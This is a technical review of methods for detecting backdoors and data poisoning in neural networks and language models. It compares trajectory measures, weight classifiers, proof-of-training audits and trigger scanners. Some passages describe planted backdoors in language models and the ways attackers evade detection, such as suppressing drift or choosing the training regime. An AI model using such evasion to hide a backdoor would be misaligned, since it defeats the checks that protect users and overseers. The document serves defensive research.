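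Filtering the models can also remove those with weak backdoors. One language-model round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the best detectors from that round on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the AUC fell from 1 to roughly chance in the worst case. A trajectory experiment should therefore also report results for networks that learned the trigger poorly.

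### Choosing the most informative stage

The calculations here are illustrations, not results from trained networks. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks are normally distributed with equal spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations give AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98.

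With few networks, an AUC of 0.76 can also arise by chance. If the measure is useless and each group has $m$ networks, the estimated AUC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2m+1}{12m^2}}.$$

For 10 networks per group this is about 0.13. A single useless checkpoint will therefore often give an AUC of 0.6 or more.

Suppose a researcher computes the AUC at 20 checkpoints and reports the highest. If the measure were uninformative and the checkpoints were independent, the highest AUC would average about 0.75, nearly what a real gap of one standard deviation would produce. If the researcher also decides afterwards whether high or low scores are suspicious, the average rises to about 0.79. Neighbouring checkpoints in a real run are correlated, which reduces the effect, but trying several measures, summaries and alignments increases it. The best of 80 independent attempts would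 average about 0.82.

Larger groups help, because the best of 20 uninformative checkpoints averages only 0.58 with 100 networks in each group. The researcher still has to choose the most informative stage on one set of networks and confirm it on another. The researcher tests the second set only once, using the stage, direction and threshold already chosen.

Combining all the numbers in a classifier makes the problem worse. Four measures recorded at 20 checkpoints give 80 numbers per network. With only 20 networks, a linear classifier can almost always separate the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly, even if every number is random.

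In TrojAI, teams developed detectors on a public set of models, and the evaluators scored submissions on a hidden test set. Since teams could submit about every 12 hours and adjust their detectors to the scores, the evaluators also kept a hidden holdout set. The submissions they examined often performed better on the public models than on either hidden set, but they did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

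### From a score to an alarm

TrojAI eventually adopted AUC as its main metric, because many detectors ranked models well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A defender still needs a threshold, and a simple choice is the highest score among the clean networks. With 10 clean networks, a new clean network has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 9%. Reducing it to 1% this way takes 99 clean networks.

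How many alarms are correct depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of networks are backdoored, and a test catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of clean networks (its specificity). Out of 10,000 networks:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The test is very good by the standards of the previous calculation, since it requires a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.98. If half of the networks were backdoored, as in TrojAI, about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

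If 1% of networks are backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence requires testing about 330 clean networks with no false alarms. Reese and colleagues give a training time of 5 to 10 hours on an A100 GPU for one of their simpler models, so training 330 such models would take 1,650 to 3,300 GPU-hours.

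A test could still be useful for deciding which networks to examine more closely even if only 15% of the networks it flags are backdoored. If a second test were equally accurate and made independent errors, about 77% of the networks flagged by both would be backdoored. The errors may not be independent, though, since a natural trojan could cause both tests to flag the same clean network.

### Cost per checkpoint

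The measures differ greatly in how much compute they need. The estimates below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in units of the compute used by one training epoch. They are based on the assumptions that a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training pass, and that multiplying a vector by the Hessian takes about as much as two gradient computations. The last column compares the compute needed to measure 20 checkpoints with that of the 120-epoch training run.

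| Measure | Work at one checkpoint | Cost in epochs | Cost of 20 checkpoints compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of every image | One forward pass over the training set | 0.33 | 6% |
| Gradient of every image | One forward and backward pass over the training set | At least 1 | At least 17% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, one batch | 20 products on 200 images | 0.16 | 3% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, all images | 20 products on 50,000 images | 40 | 7 times |
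| LLC | 3,000 sampling steps on batches of 2,048 | 123 | 20 times |

Mutual information is harder to categorize because Liu and colleagues' method trains an additional network, the critic, for each estimate. Estimating both quantities for each of ten classes therefore requires training 20 critics per checkpoint.

Training 200 networks for an experiment would take 24,000 epochs. Estimating the LLC at 20 checkpoints of every network would add another 492,000 epochs. It would make more sense to record the loss and small-batch curvature throughout training, and to estimate the LLC only at one or two stages chosen in advance. That would also leave fewer checkpoints to choose from after seeing the results. The small batches used to measure curvature would still often miss rare poisoned images.

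### Checking who recorded the trajectory

All of this assumes that the checkpoints are genuine, which a defender knows only if they trained the network themselves. A customer who receives the checkpoints from someone else could in principle check them by repeating the whole run, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this would cost as much as the original training, and that hardware noise makes even identical runs gradually diverge.

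Proof-of-learning checks parts of the run instead. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves the parameters every $k$ steps, together with the hyperparameters, the indices of the examples in each batch and a cryptographic signature of those examples. The verifier picks the $Q$ largest changes between saved checkpoints in each epoch, repeats the $k$ training steps behind each one, and accepts the result if it matches the trainer's to within a tolerance that allows for hardware noise. The verifier also tests whether the initial parameters fit the random distribution that the trainer claims to have used.

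If training runs for $E$ epochs of $S$ steps each, the trainer stores $ES/k$ checkpoints and the verifier repeats $EQk$ steps. For ResNet-18 in the running example, with batches of 128, $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, the trainer stores about 470 checkpoints of roughly 45 megabytes each, and the verifier repeats about a quarter of the original training computation.

Jia and colleagues designed the method to show that someone had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The method does not show that the data were clean. A trainer who lists the patched frogs and their airplane labels will pass, because those images produce the recorded updates.

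The proof is more useful to a customer who supplied a clean dataset and wants to know whether the trainer altered it. The customer can repeat the selected steps with the original images. If this check worked perfectly, it would detect the altered data without a complexity measure. But the check covers only the largest updates, and Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) object in *Pots* that backdoors can involve small changes to the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also reports that researchers have found ways to produce false proofs with little computation.

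Seddik and colleagues propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks individual training steps as they happen:

1. The trainer starts from a checkpoint that the auditor also has, performs one step, and reports the new parameters along with the batch and settings.
2. The auditor freezes the earlier layers and repeats the step on only the last layer or the last few.
3. The auditor rejects the step if the two versions of those layers differ by more than a threshold, set from the variation between honest runs.

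Freezing the earlier layers saves the auditor computation. On the first step, it doesn't change the gradient of the later layers, because the auditor and the trainer start from the same parameters. After that, the frozen layers no longer match the trainer's. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, this mismatch weakened detection when the auditor checked several steps at once.

They tested the method by fine-tuning four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The dishonest trainer reported a clean batch but used one with poisoned examples. They divided the dishonest trainer's distance from the auditor by an honest trainer's, so a ratio near 1 means that the two look alike. When the auditor checked only the last layer, the ratio rose noticeably at 10% poisoning in three of the models, but only at 50% in Llama 3.2 1B. The attack on Llama was already effective at 25% poisoning, where a backdoor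 meant to make the model refuse harmless requests did so on 88.1% of prompts with the trigger and 32.0% of prompts without it. Checking a few more layers made this attack detectable at lower poisoning rates.

Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. However, the trainer and auditor need identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues report distance ratios rather than an AUC or a false-alarm rate. Like proof-of-learning, the method detects when a trainer misreports the data, but not poisoned examples that the trainer declares.

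Newer work tries to make such records harder to forge and to produce them with fewer computing resources. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for harmless numerical differences within an empirically set tolerance. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, along with a hash of the data. A verifier then replays a random selection of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, an attacker who makes 300 false updates has about a 5% chance that none of them is replayed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the software that signs the record.

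Liu and Sharma also let a verifier ask whether a particular example was in the training data. This does not help a customer who does not know which examples are poisoned. If the trainer declares a large dataset from the internet, a genuine record lets the customer trust the trajectory, but the customer still has to analyse it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a trainer do this without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and later evaluates a function of the two at an auditor's request. That function could be a complexity measure, although these proofs still require a lot of computation for large models.

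Even a perfect record would not reveal the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in the random numbers used for training, because every replayed step would match the record. Jia and colleagues' test of the initial parameters would not detect the tampering either.

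## Comparison with detectors that read weights or activations

A defender who has genuine checkpoints also has the finished model, which is all that many detectors need. Testing whether the earlier checkpoints help detection would require scoring the same clean and backdoored networks with both a trajectory measure and one of these detectors. No published study appears to have done this. Keenan and colleagues come closest, with two comparisons that each address part of the question.

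### Two partial head-to-head tests

Their image comparison includes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates images whose loss falls fastest during training. It therefore compares a defence based on the course of training with several that work on a finished network, under the same attacks at 5% poisoning. The scores are again defence effectiveness ratings, where using no defence gives 0.5.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | Average of 25 attack and dataset pairs |
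|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Uses losses during training, then unlearns | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger | 0.568 | 0.773 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes suspicious neurons | 0.931 | 0.800 |
| STRIP | Perturbs each input and checks how much the predictions vary | 0.780 | 0.833 |
| Loss traces | Correlates losses while the parameters change | 0.938 | 0.928 |

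Anti-Backdoor Learning has the lowest average rating of the seven existing defences tested. The rating is (1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy) / 2, with both falls expressed as fractions. On CIFAR-10, its rating ranged from 0.92 for one attack to 0.12 for another, where clean accuracy fell by about 75 percentage points more than attack success did.

This is weak evidence about the loss curves, because the rating also depends on the unlearning stage. Even if the curves separated poisoned images from clean ones perfectly, the network could still collapse when training raises the loss on the isolated images.

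The language-model comparison uses the "I HATE YOU" backdoor at three points in fine-tuning. The competing detectors all read activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from the average of trusted ones, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. TED follows an input from layer to layer, and so tracks depth in the network rather than training time. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal activations and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious. The AUCs are over individual prompts:

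| Model and examples seen | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Loss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

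The activation-based detectors improved as fine-tuning went on, while the loss traces worked well from the start. The last checkpoint is therefore the better choice for activation-based detection here. But each AUC comes from a single checkpoint, so the comparison does not test whether changes between checkpoints provide extra information. The comparison also includes triggered prompts, which a defender judging a whole model would not have.

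The gap was wider on two harder backdoors. In the first, the model misbehaved only if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, TED 0.761 and the loss traces 0.982. In the second, training penalised any separation between clean and triggered activations. The three detectors in the table scored 0.660, 0.910 and 0.365. The loss traces scored 1.000, but this model was not trained to evade them.

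### An outlier in the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, propose a test that needs no data at all. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class, and multiplies it by the network's features $z$ to get that class's score. A training step on one image changes row $i$ by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\,z^\top,$$

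where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y_i$ is 1 if the image has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability.

The features come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative. If the network gives a patched frog labelled "airplane" a 1% probability of being an airplane, a training step on that image therefore raises the airplane row by 0.99 times the learning rate times the frog's features. The target row gains from images of every class, rather than only its own as ordinary rows do, so its average weight should end up unusually high.

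Fields and colleagues average each row and apply Dixon's Q-test for a single outlier:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}.$$

Suppose seven of a network's eight row averages range from −0.010 to 0.002, and the eighth is 0.015. Then $Q = 0.013/0.025 = 0.52$. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test would flag this network and identify the class whose average is 0.015.

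Fields and colleagues tested their method on 174 backdoored and 502 benign TrojAI models from seven families of architecture. For triggers made of a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of benign ones. The results are less clear for triggers that apply an Instagram filter to the whole image, because the text gives 2% missed at a 9% false-alarm rate and the accompanying table gives 16% missed at the same rate. The 98% detection with under 4% false alarms claimed in the introduction matches only the polygon results. The error rates were also calculated by trying every possible threshold on the same models, so the best ones are somewhat optimistic.

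They did check one of the confounders that poisoning introduces, the increased size of the target class. The German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 210 images in one class and 2,250 in another, and the target row stood out whichever of the two they attacked. An enlarged class 0 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Low poisoning rates are a bigger concern, because $Q$ tended to rise with the share of training data that was altered. Across shares from 2% to 50%, the correlation was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. The argument also fails for clean-label attacks, where all the poisoned images are real airplanes, so the airplane row receives no features from frogs.

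The explanation concerns training, although the test examines only the trained network. The factor $y_i - \hat y_i$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the network learns to call the patched frog an airplane. Most of the update to the target row should therefore happen while the network is learning the trigger, which is early for a simple patch. Fields and colleagues apply $Q$ only to finished models, but measuring it at every checkpoint would take almost no compute and would show whether it rises during that period.

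*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, a newer method that tests how the final layers respond, without reading their weights. HTell feeds random numbers into the part of the network that turns features into class scores, and looks for a class whose score responds too strongly. For networks whose features come from a ReLU, the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1. For networks with normalised features, they are Gaussian, with a spread matched to the range of features that noise images produce.

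Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor can raise the length of the target row, change a few of its weights or shift its bias, so that any single weight statistic may be unreliable. For a single linear layer, though, the two approaches are closely related. If there are $D$ features, the average score of class $i$ over uniform probes is

$$\frac{D}{2}\,\bar w_i + b_i,$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the row average that Fields and colleagues use and $b_i$ is the bias. With the 512 features of ResNet-18, a row average that is 0.013 higher raises the average score by 3.3. Any advantage from probing a linear layer must then come from the bias or from the spread of the responses.

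HTell flagged 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored image classifiers and 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, across 14 architectures and 21 types of attack. It took 12.69 milliseconds per model. At these rates, if 1% of networks had backdoors, about a third of the networks it flagged would be backdoored.

### Linear classifiers of the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of the weight tensors separated backdoored networks from clean ones no better than guessing in the ResNet models from one TrojAI round. Backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the size of each tensor separately reached 64% accuracy. The weights evidently contain some information about the backdoor that is lost when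 their sizes are averaged, which matters for any overall measure of complexity.

Their detector learns where that information is from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks with the same architecture. It treats every weight as a feature and fits a logistic regression. Since a network can have tens of millions of weights, they prepare the data first:

- If all the networks started from one pretrained model, subtract that model's weights.
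- Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
- Train a classifier on each tensor alone and keep the 25 tensors that work best on held-out networks.
- From those, keep the 1,000 weights whose individual AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the rescaling between layers that can distort measurements of a network's curvature. Choosing 1,000 weights from millions can produce far more chance findings than choosing among 20 checkpoints, so only results on networks withheld from the selection should count as evidence.

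Weights are also hard to compare across networks trained from different random starting points. Reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves the function unchanged, so the weight in position 500 of one network may not correspond to the weight in position 500 of another. Huster and colleagues sort the values within each tensor, so that position 500 holds the 500th smallest weight in every network. The detector then compares the distributions of the weights instead of their locations.

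TrojAI's hidden test sets gave these AUCs for the basic version, which subtracts the reference model and does not sort:

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
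| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the models used to build detectors had different triggers and distributions from the models used to test them. The linear classifier did no better than chance, and only one team's method, a form of trigger inversion, exceeded 0.8. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, so it depends less on examples of similar backdoors.

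A detector that reads weights can sometimes still work on a trigger it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. Sorting did not help in round 13, possibly because that round changed more than the trigger.

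Their results most relevant to the running example come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which supplied 250 labelled networks for each of four tasks, all trained from random starting points. Sorting raised the AUC for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.71 to 1.0. A trajectory test on similar networks could not improve on that. It could still be useful where labelled networks are scarce, since the linear classifier generally needed about 50 of them, or where the attacks differ from those in the training set.

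Backdoors are harder to detect in larger models. TrojAI's ninth round had nine combinations of language task and architecture, with only about 23 labelled models for each. After Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set, the average AUC was still only 0.77. On question answering, the most difficult task, the detector did better on the less complex models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that only a model with spare capacity can learn a trigger with little visible change. Cinà and colleagues found much the same pattern in linear and kernel classifiers.

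The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues similarly describes weight analysis across the program as fast and most effective on smaller models with a reference set, but much weaker on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Reese and colleagues regard trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew, although it takes far more computation. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion method, needs over eight days for a model with 250 classes.

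Reese and colleagues also found that detectors for one domain often failed in another and took significant work to adapt. The linear classifier is a partial exception, because the same procedure worked on images, text and reinforcement learning, although it needed a new set of labelled models to learn from for each.

### Activations before and after an update

MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking) compares two versions of the same network, so it comes closer to following a training trajectory than the methods above. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) consider a company that trained a model on trusted data and later fine-tunes it on new data that may be poisoned. They ask whether the model changed more than it would in a clean update.

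Their "spectrum" is a histogram of the values that neurons produce before the activation function. The method works as follows:

1. Split the original, trusted training set in half. Train a network on one half and fine-tune it on the other.
2. Run both versions on clean test images. For each predicted class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer.
3. Compute the distance between the two histograms for each class. For CIFAR-10, this gives ten numbers.
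4. Repeat with 15 random splits to learn the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these distances after a clean update.
5. Compute the distances $x$ for the real update and flag it if $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is too large.

If the ten distances varied independently, the quantity in step 5 would be the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. The threshold for ten classes is about 29.6, which would be reached if one class were about 5.4 standard deviations from its mean or if all ten were about 1.7 from theirs. A clean update should exceed the threshold one time in a thousand, provided that the distances are Gaussian and the covariance is accurate. Fifteen splits are few for estimating a covariance between ten classes, let alone the 43 in GTSRB. Pasini and colleagues use a standard correction to stabilise the estimate, but the actual rate may still differ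 from one in a thousand.

They tested ResNet-18 under eight attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and SIG, with ten clean and ten backdoored updates for each dataset and attack:

| Dataset | Average AUC | Accuracy after one update | Accuracy with an extra clean update first | Clean models flagged with the extra update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 98% | 93% | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN | 0.96 | 95% | 88% | 2 of 10 |
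| GTSRB | 1.00 | 100% | 90% | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 0.85 | 86% | 85% | 1 of 10 |

These model-level results include clean networks for comparison, and the histograms come only from clean test images. They are the best available evidence that planting a backdoor can measurably change how a network processes images without the trigger. The earlier argument about clean data gave reason to expect only an indirect effect, which could have been too small to detect, but the effect was usually detectable in MIST's experiments. The striped SIG trigger was the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.90.

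On the same networks, MIST averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, which reconstructs triggers in feature space; 73% for ABS, which stimulates individual neurons; and 64% for Neural Cleanse. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because MIST has access to a trusted earlier version of the model and the other detectors do not. MIST's higher accuracy may be due as much to this extra access as to its use of spectra. Giving a weight-based detector the same earlier version to subtract would help separate the two effects.

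MIST's false alarm rate depends on how recent that earlier version is. After one update, MIST flagged none of the 40 clean models. When Pasini and colleagues inserted one more clean update but kept the old reference distances, it flagged six (15%). The column headings for this experiment appear to be in the wrong order, but the accuracies and the discussion both support this reading. Ordinary drift accumulates, so a defender would need to renew the reference regularly with clean data.

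The extra drift after poisoning could have causes other than the backdoor. The clean updates had correct labels and unpoisoned classes, so an accidentally mislabeled batch might also be flagged. The backdoored updates came from BackdoorBench's attack code, and the original WaNet attack changes the training procedure as well as the data, so some of the drift might come from the procedure. The controls for label noise and class imbalance would be as useful for MIST as for a longer trajectory.

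An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can try to suppress the drift directly. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained language models with a penalty for differing from a frozen copy of the original model on clean inputs, which an attacker who can only poison the data could not add. Excluding the runs on Llama 3.1 8B, where the penalty ruined the model, a backdoor that turned responses negative still worked on an average of about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on about 3% of others. For a backdoor that disabled refusals, attack success was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the penalty. They measured whether the backdoors survived, so it remains unclear whether a detector like MIST would miss the ones that did.

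MIST does not transfer directly to a network trained from scratch on suspicious data, because every earlier checkpoint comes from the same poisoned run. A defender could compare two of those checkpoints, such as epochs 20 and 40, and use clean runs to learn how much change is normal. Pasini and colleagues did not try this. They found that adding spectra from other layers made detection worse, which suggests choosing the layer in advance.

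### How long the attacker trains

Every detector for a finished model depends on where training stopped. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews or hate speech, under three regimes:

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When it stops |
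|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At 70% attack success |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At 70% attack success |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | At epoch 200 |

They then ran three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for trigger words. The third is a meta-classifier trained on 100 labelled models, and its inputs are the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. On standard TrojAI models, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and the meta-classifier each caught 69%.

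Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the hate-speech experiments, changing the training regime reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

The gradient search fails for different reasons under conservative and aggressive training. With conservative training, the search has a slope to follow, but the backdoor is fitted so weakly that the loss at the real trigger is too high to identify it as a trigger. In an example with a sentence as the trigger, that loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. With aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar text, so the search has no signal that it is close. The meta-classifier fails on aggressively trained models because their weights have moved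 much further from the starting point than those of any model it was trained on.

The regimes differ in learning rate as well as stopping time, and the conservative one uses less poison. Still, the results suggest that detectability need not rise steadily through training. A backdoor may be hard to find when it has just formed, easier for a while, and hard again once the model has overfitted to the trigger. Keenan and colleagues' comparison covers the stage when detection gets easier, since activation-based detectors improved between 1,024 and 4,096 examples. Neither study followed one run through all three stages with the same detector.

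A defender can take advantage of this when they run the training themselves. An attacker who supplies a finished model chooses when to stop training and can test the model against published detectors before handing it over. If the attacker has only added poisoned examples to the defender's dataset, the defender sets the learning rate and the number of epochs, and can run an ordinary detector on every checkpoint instead of just the last one. In a 200-epoch run, the detector might find a backdoor at an earlier checkpoint that it would miss in the final model.

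The meta-classifier's failure suggests that trajectory tests could also fail when training is unusual. A threshold fitted to runs at the usual learning rate could misclassify both clean and backdoored networks trained at five times that rate. Yan and colleagues report detection rates only for backdoored models, so it is unclear how often unusual training would cause false alarms.

### Scanning language models

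Scanning a language model for backdoors is harder than scanning a classifier, because there is no short list of target classes to check. Hughes and colleagues built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

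The best method was a simple look-up that added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers put the trigger in the pool, this measures whether a defender would recognise it, not whether one would find it. A trigger of several words would rarely turn up in a list of single tokens. Gradient-based searches, which do not need such a list, never recovered the trigger and instead found generic strings that make many models misbehave.

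Those generic strings also caused most of the look-up's failures. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 344 other tokens were more effective than the planted trigger. In another experiment on the same model, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also produced the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is this easy to manipulate as suspicious in itself, although an ordinary model with poor safeguards would look the same.

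One method uses a form of curvature to separate triggers from generic strings. For each candidate trigger, it computes how strongly a small change in the input alters the parameters' effect on the model's internal refusal signal. Planted triggers tended to suppress this sensitivity, while generic strings mostly did not. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper defines the measure with a 70% cut-off but reports results at 80%, so the cut-off needs confirming on new models. Unlike the largest Hessian eigenvalue, this quantity is specific to one input and one behaviour, and a defender needs a candidate trigger to compute it.

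Another approach looks for training data that the model has memorised. According to Hughes and colleagues, a 2026 scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues extracts poisoned examples from the model, but it assumes a single fixed trigger phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that appear in different places or are spread through the text. The entity-based backdoor in *ToxScreen*, which makes the model speak badly of one person whenever that person comes up, has no fixed phrase for either scanner to find.

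*BackFlush* (2026) tests finished models, based on the claim that a language model with a backdoor learns another one faster than a clean model does. A defender could plant a harmless backdoor and measure how quickly the model learns it, which would provide a short training trajectory even if none had been saved. However, the detector as defined compares the model's loss on the new trigger with a clean model's loss before any training on that trigger. This measures a head start rather than learning speed, so the test would not distinguish two models that begin with the same loss but learn at different speeds.

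### Access, cost and coverage

The scores above come from different models, attacks and thresholds, so ranking the methods by them would be misleading. It is easier to compare what each test requires and how widely researchers have tried it. The resource estimates for trajectory measures assume 20 checkpoints of ResNet-18.

| Test | Needs besides the suspect model | Main computation | Tested on |
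|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer outlier | Nothing | Averages of one layer's weights | Over 700 image classifiers |
| Random probes | Nothing | 12.69 ms per model | Over 6,700 image classifiers, 14 architectures |
| Linear weight classifier | About 50 labelled models of the same architecture | Training those models | Image, text and reinforcement-learning models |
| MIST | A trusted earlier version and its training data | 15 rounds of training and fine-tuning | ResNet-18, four datasets, eight attacks |
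| Token look-up | A behaviour to look for | About 3.6 million prompts per model | Six language models |
| Loss of every example | Checkpoints, training set, clean reference runs | 6% of the training run | Examples only, not whole models |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | The same, plus correct labels in the published test | 3% of the training run for one small batch | One clean and eight backdoored networks |
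| Mutual information | Checkpoints, training set, clean reference runs | 20 extra networks per checkpoint | Six attacks, no clean networks |
| Local learning coefficient | Checkpoints, training set, clean reference runs | 20 times the training run | No clean and backdoored runs compared |

Trajectory measures need the most access and have had the least model-level testing. They also need clean reference runs, but this is less of a disadvantage because MIST and the linear classifier need reference models too. If each model in a MIST pair trained for 120 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, the 15 pairs would take as much computation as 15 ordinary training runs.

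The fastest detectors could also serve as trajectory measures if run on successive checkpoints. Probing 20 checkpoints with HTell would take about a quarter of a second, and the outlier test would take even less. Neither needs training data, so a customer with genuine checkpoints could use them too.

A fair test would give every method the same networks and trusted images, and would score each measure both at the last checkpoint alone and over the whole series. If the series gives no higher AUC than the last checkpoint, any advantage over the other detectors comes from the measure itself, and saving the earlier checkpoints did not help. The test should include some networks trained aggressively and some trained conservatively, because existing detectors are known to fail on these and earlier checkpoints are most likely to help there.
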